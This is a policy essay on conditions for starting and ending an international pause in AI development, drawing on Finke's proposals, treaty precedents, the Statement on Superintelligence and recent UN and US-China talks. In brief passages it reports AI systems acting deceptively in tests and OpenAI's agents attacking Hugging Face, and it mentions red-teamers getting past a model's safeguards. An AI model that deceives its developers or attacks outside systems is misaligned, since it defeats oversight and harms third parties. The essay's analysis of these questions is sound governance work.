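In 2020, someone might have said that developers should pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen such behaviour in tests. Supporters of such a pause accept that people can argue about whether a particular model met the condition, but they think a pause is justified when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if that isn't certain. Development would resume only after safety researchers, at a minimum, had agreed on suitable safeguards and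 developers had put them in place.

People get used to each new ability, and a company close to a threshold has a strong reason to decide that the threshold was too low. xAI removed its draft thresholds, and Anthropic has revised several of its own. An imagined promise from 2020 at least avoids this problem, because someone who wants to release a model next month can't weaken it.

Nobody knows which conditions for stopping developers would have accepted in 2020, so someone who already wants a stop can invent them. In hindsight, it is easy to choose conditions that models have met and forget the ones they haven't. A person who made deception a condition in 2020 might also have assumed that it would appear only in systems far more capable than today's. If so, a model that deceives people in a test but couldn't do much harm would meet the condition without being what that person was worried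 about.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence that those particular models were safe enough, but it doesn't prove that the old conditions were too cautious, because the next models will be more capable. The proposed condition for resuming work is also very demanding. Safety researchers disagree about a lot, so a pause that required their agreement could last indefinitely.

A more defensible version would use only conditions that companies published, with their dates. When a company changed one, outsiders could ask whether it had learned that the capability was less dangerous or only that stopping would have greater downsides. Anthropic gave the first kind of reason in 2024, when it stopped treating early signs of self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2026, it gave mostly the second kind. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell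 which kind of reason led to a change, because companies revise their frameworks without recording and justifying the changes.

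## Who would decide when a stop begins and ends?

AI companies have so far judged for themselves whether they met their own stopping conditions. OpenAI decided both when Astra became Critical and whether its safeguards were good enough. A treaty could give such decisions to an outsider, who would have more to decide if the text were vaguer. The outsider would mostly have to count operations under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a ban on superintelligence that specified no technical mechanism would require deciding which experiments it covered and, perhaps decades later, whether the world still needed it.

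### Asking a council of experts

Governments could appoint a council of AI safety specialists and loosen the limits only when it approves. Finke, in a July 2026 paper on how a stop should end, points out that they would first have to choose what to ask the council. The question could be very broad, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. (As printed, his example would end the treaty if it substantially lowered the risk, which must be a slip for the reverse.) He expects governments to dislike this arrangement because the council might worry more about rogue AI than about unemployment, or be more cautious than they are, and they would be giving up a decision they consider theirs.

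Whether to stop depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and on how bad it would be to miss a necessary stop compared with making an unnecessary one. Specialists know more than ministers about the likelihood, but they have no special authority on how much delay to new medicines is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. A council of specialists that declares AI "safe enough" has judged both how large the risk is and how much risk is tolerable. Governments could instead set the tolerable risk in advance and ask the council only whether the actual risk is lower. They could still influence the answer through appointments, by nominating optimists if they wanted to resume development or pessimists if they wanted to hold back a rival.

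Finke also considers narrower questions, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The council would decide whether researchers had solved each problem on an agreed list. One problem might be to build a useful AI system with a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements. Another might be to explain a capable model's outputs through a complete list of the concepts it uses.

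A third possible condition for ending the stop is that a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a study Finke cites, paid testers attacked a protected model for 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council that ruled after the private test would have lifted the stop too early. Finke doesn't recommend any of these conditions and thinks none would be enough alone.

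### Leaving the trigger to safety institutes

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2024, public AI safety institutes would decide when a stop begins. These institutes test models for governments in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes judged that AI had come too close to loss of control. Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, could continue. A general system could also continue if its developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000.

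The proposal's supporters chose the institutes for their expertise in testing models and their independence from the companies. One critic objected that a plan isn't a solution if it leaves the crucial detail to someone else. But every treaty with a capability trigger has to delegate some of the detail, and evaluators can revise a test much faster than diplomats can revise a treaty.

A bigger problem is that governments fund the institutes and can change their purpose. In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. An institute would probably face the most pressure when its country was ahead and had the most to lose by stopping. The institutes could also disagree. If each country followed its own institute, the treaty would hold back whichever country had the most cautious evaluators.

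### Letting governments decide

Scher and colleagues leave the main decisions to governments, initially those of the United States and China. They would add other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but want to keep the number small so that members can change the treaty quickly. Governments have a more legitimate claim than a council or an institute to decide how much risk to accept. But they also have the strongest reasons to decide badly, since a government may want to resume early if its companies are ahead or prolong the stop if they are behind.

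The voting rule matters as much as who votes. Suppose five governments must all agree before a stop begins, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger in time. If they judge independently, all five will recognise it in only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. If any one of them could start a stop alone, a real danger would nearly always trigger one. But if each also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them would start a stop needlessly.

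Requiring unanimity makes more sense for ending a stop than for starting one, because it lets a single doubtful government prevent the others from resuming too soon. But it also lets a government prolong the stop for its own advantage. Finke mentions proposals for countries to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. He assumes that governments won't have this technology and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

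### Finke's four tests for a lifting condition

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a cap on training computation, and asks what should let them raise it. He judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition should hold only when the danger has really fallen. Companies will work hard to satisfy it whatever its purpose, and others may try to keep the limits after AI has become safe.
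- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds, using evidence that all the parties trust.
- Precedent: earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

Finke ranks them in that order, assuming that governments fear AI roughly as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war. He cites as evidence that many leading figures in AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and he argues that any government willing to negotiate limits would probably share their concern. But a government might also negotiate to slow a rival down, and it would then probably care more about its own freedom to leave than about accuracy.

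| Lifting condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no built-in end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
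| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and they aren't entirely consistent. When there is no lifting condition, he grades precedent as medium in his table but low in his text.

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is also the hardest to define, as the list of research problems showed. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the danger may not have fallen by the time it expires. Developers who expect the limits to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to push for the limits to end.

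Incidents can be counted, and one database that Finke cites lists 370 for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But the count could be manipulated, because someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A period with few incidents would also be evidence only about the models that the treaty allows, not about the more powerful ones that governments would be deciding whether to allow.

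A global AI project would reduce the pressure to race because the companies would no longer be competing, but its managers would still have to decide when to slow down. The project might also become more powerful than some of its member states, so governments might never create it and the condition might never be met.

### How existing treaties end

None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly cover the case of a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Some treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, have no time limit. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, any party could end the whole agreement after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and it didn't have to give a reason. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year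 term that could be extended by up to five years. The two governments agreed on the extension a month before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

Several treaties let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President George W. Bush said was hindering defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its departure. In both cases the country that wanted to leave judged whether the events were extraordinary enough. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons adds a restriction that might suit an AI agreement, under which a country at war remains bound until the war is over.

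Leaving out an exit clause wouldn't make a stop permanent. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A country can also leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only in narrow cases. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

### Five years, then a new decision

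Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Five years would give governments time to learn how a stop affects safety research before they write the conditions. But if they couldn't agree on anything in that time, the treaty would seemingly lapse, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, disagreement would instead prolong the prohibition, which continues until its conditions hold.

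Any party could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke is thinking of a non-member that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw and resume AI development before the newcomer overtook them. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

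A four-month notice period may favor the country that leaves over those that stay. A departing member that still had its large chip clusters could finish a training run above the cap within hours of its notice expiring. The longer notice period and surrender of chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues would protect the remaining members better. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

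A limit on computation needs a condition for lifting it, because computation is a proxy for danger. If researchers learned to make large models safe, the cap would still forbid them. Finke thinks a limit defined by the danger itself might never need lifting, and suggests restricting systems that can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level without help.

Even those examples are imperfect, since people might one day learn to control a self-replicating system. A ban on "AI that nobody can control" would come closer to what Finke describes, because it would stop covering a system once people could control it. But someone would have to judge whether they could, so a series of decisions about what the ban means would replace the decision to lift it.

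### What would count as "broad scientific consensus"?

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition. Scientists must broadly agree that developing superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly back the decision. These are minimum conditions, so someone would still have to decide whether to lift the ban once both were met. Because the statement says "will", scientists would have to agree that developers are actually going to build superintelligence safely, as well as that a safe method exists.

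If a stop depends on scientific consensus, someone has to measure that consensus, perhaps with a survey. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% put the chance lower. If consensus means that most researchers think the risk is below 10%, it already existed in 2023. If it means that nine in ten think so, it was a long way off. Under either definition, researchers could still put the risk of extinction at 9%, which few people would call safe.

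Who is asked could change the result as much as the threshold does. Many conference authors have never worked on safety, while safety researchers may have entered the field because they were already worried. Many of the people who understand the newest systems best work for AI companies. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks matter and which remedies look promising. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but thinks opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

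### Whose buy-in?

Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus. A government could hold a referendum, or repeat the Future of Life Institute's poll each year until most people no longer wanted to wait. But poll results depend heavily on the wording, and companies could spend heavily on a campaign. If American voters approved superintelligence in a national vote, everyone in India would share the risk without having had a say. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but no institution exists to hold one or make the losing countries accept the result.

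One reader of Mowshowitz's post about the Statement asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of its conditions. He suspected that they were an excuse to hold back visible AI more or less forever, until a secret military project or China went ahead regardless. People took up mobile phones willingly, which is a kind of buy-in, but only after companies had put them on sale. The Statement's signers want approval beforehand, which hardly any technology has needed. They would reply that AI should need it because it could kill everyone, a threat that hardly any other technology has posed.

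### "Until proven safe"

Dean Ball said he could have let a call never to build superintelligence go unchallenged, but he objected to these conditions for lifting the ban. He didn't understand "how existing research could really proceed, in practice" under a ban that lasts until someone proves the technology safe. Mowshowitz, like Kokotajlo, reads the conditions as a compromise. He suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too, though in different words.

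Ball's worry makes sense if the ban comes with an authority that licenses research. Scientists would have to study advanced AI to show that it was safe, and the authority would decide which studies were too dangerous to allow. But a permanent ban would raise much the same difficulty, because officials would still have to decide which research came too close to superintelligence. The only difference is that they wouldn't have to decide when to lift the ban.

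Ball's phrase is also stricter than the Statement, which asks for consensus and doesn't mention proof. The difference is important because proof may be impossible. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since never building it would also have large downsides. Simeon, another participant in the exchange, argued that developers can prove safety before they build. If Mowshowitz is right, "until proven safe" means "never", which is the policy Ball said he could have let pass.

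Experience couldn't supply the evidence for a very low risk either. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that the chance of losing control of a system was below the 0.002% a year in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. If the yearly chance is p, then n systems all run for a year without trouble with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3/p = 3/0.00002 = 150,000.

The regulator would therefore need 150,000 trouble-free years of operation from systems as capable as the one she was judging, so she would have to allow such systems to run before she had the evidence to decide whether to allow them.

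Evidence of safety would therefore have to come from theory and tests on weaker systems. It could justify some confidence, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Yoshua Bengio said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

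### Has any official body taken on the job?

Bengio was speaking as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the closest thing now to an international expert council. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the places, according to the Inquirer. But the panel can't make decisions, because the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts it to assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), but governments don't have to act on it.

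The panel has nevertheless begun the kind of risk assessment that a trigger would need. In September it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The panel found that containing this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. A body with the power to order a stop would have had to decide whether these findings justified one.

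The United States opposes giving an international body that power. According to the Inquirer, an American official complained that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent way" and said his country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. In November, António Guterres asked states to develop their framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

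The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After that summit, the White House announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* noted that he made no commitment to limit AI development.

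Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi also called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Many calls for a stop have the same aim, but the leaders did not announce a test for whether AI was still under control or say who would apply one.

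The incident channel is the closest thing to a trigger, since a stop could begin with a warning from one government to the other. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The governments also have not announced any duty to halt anything after a warning.
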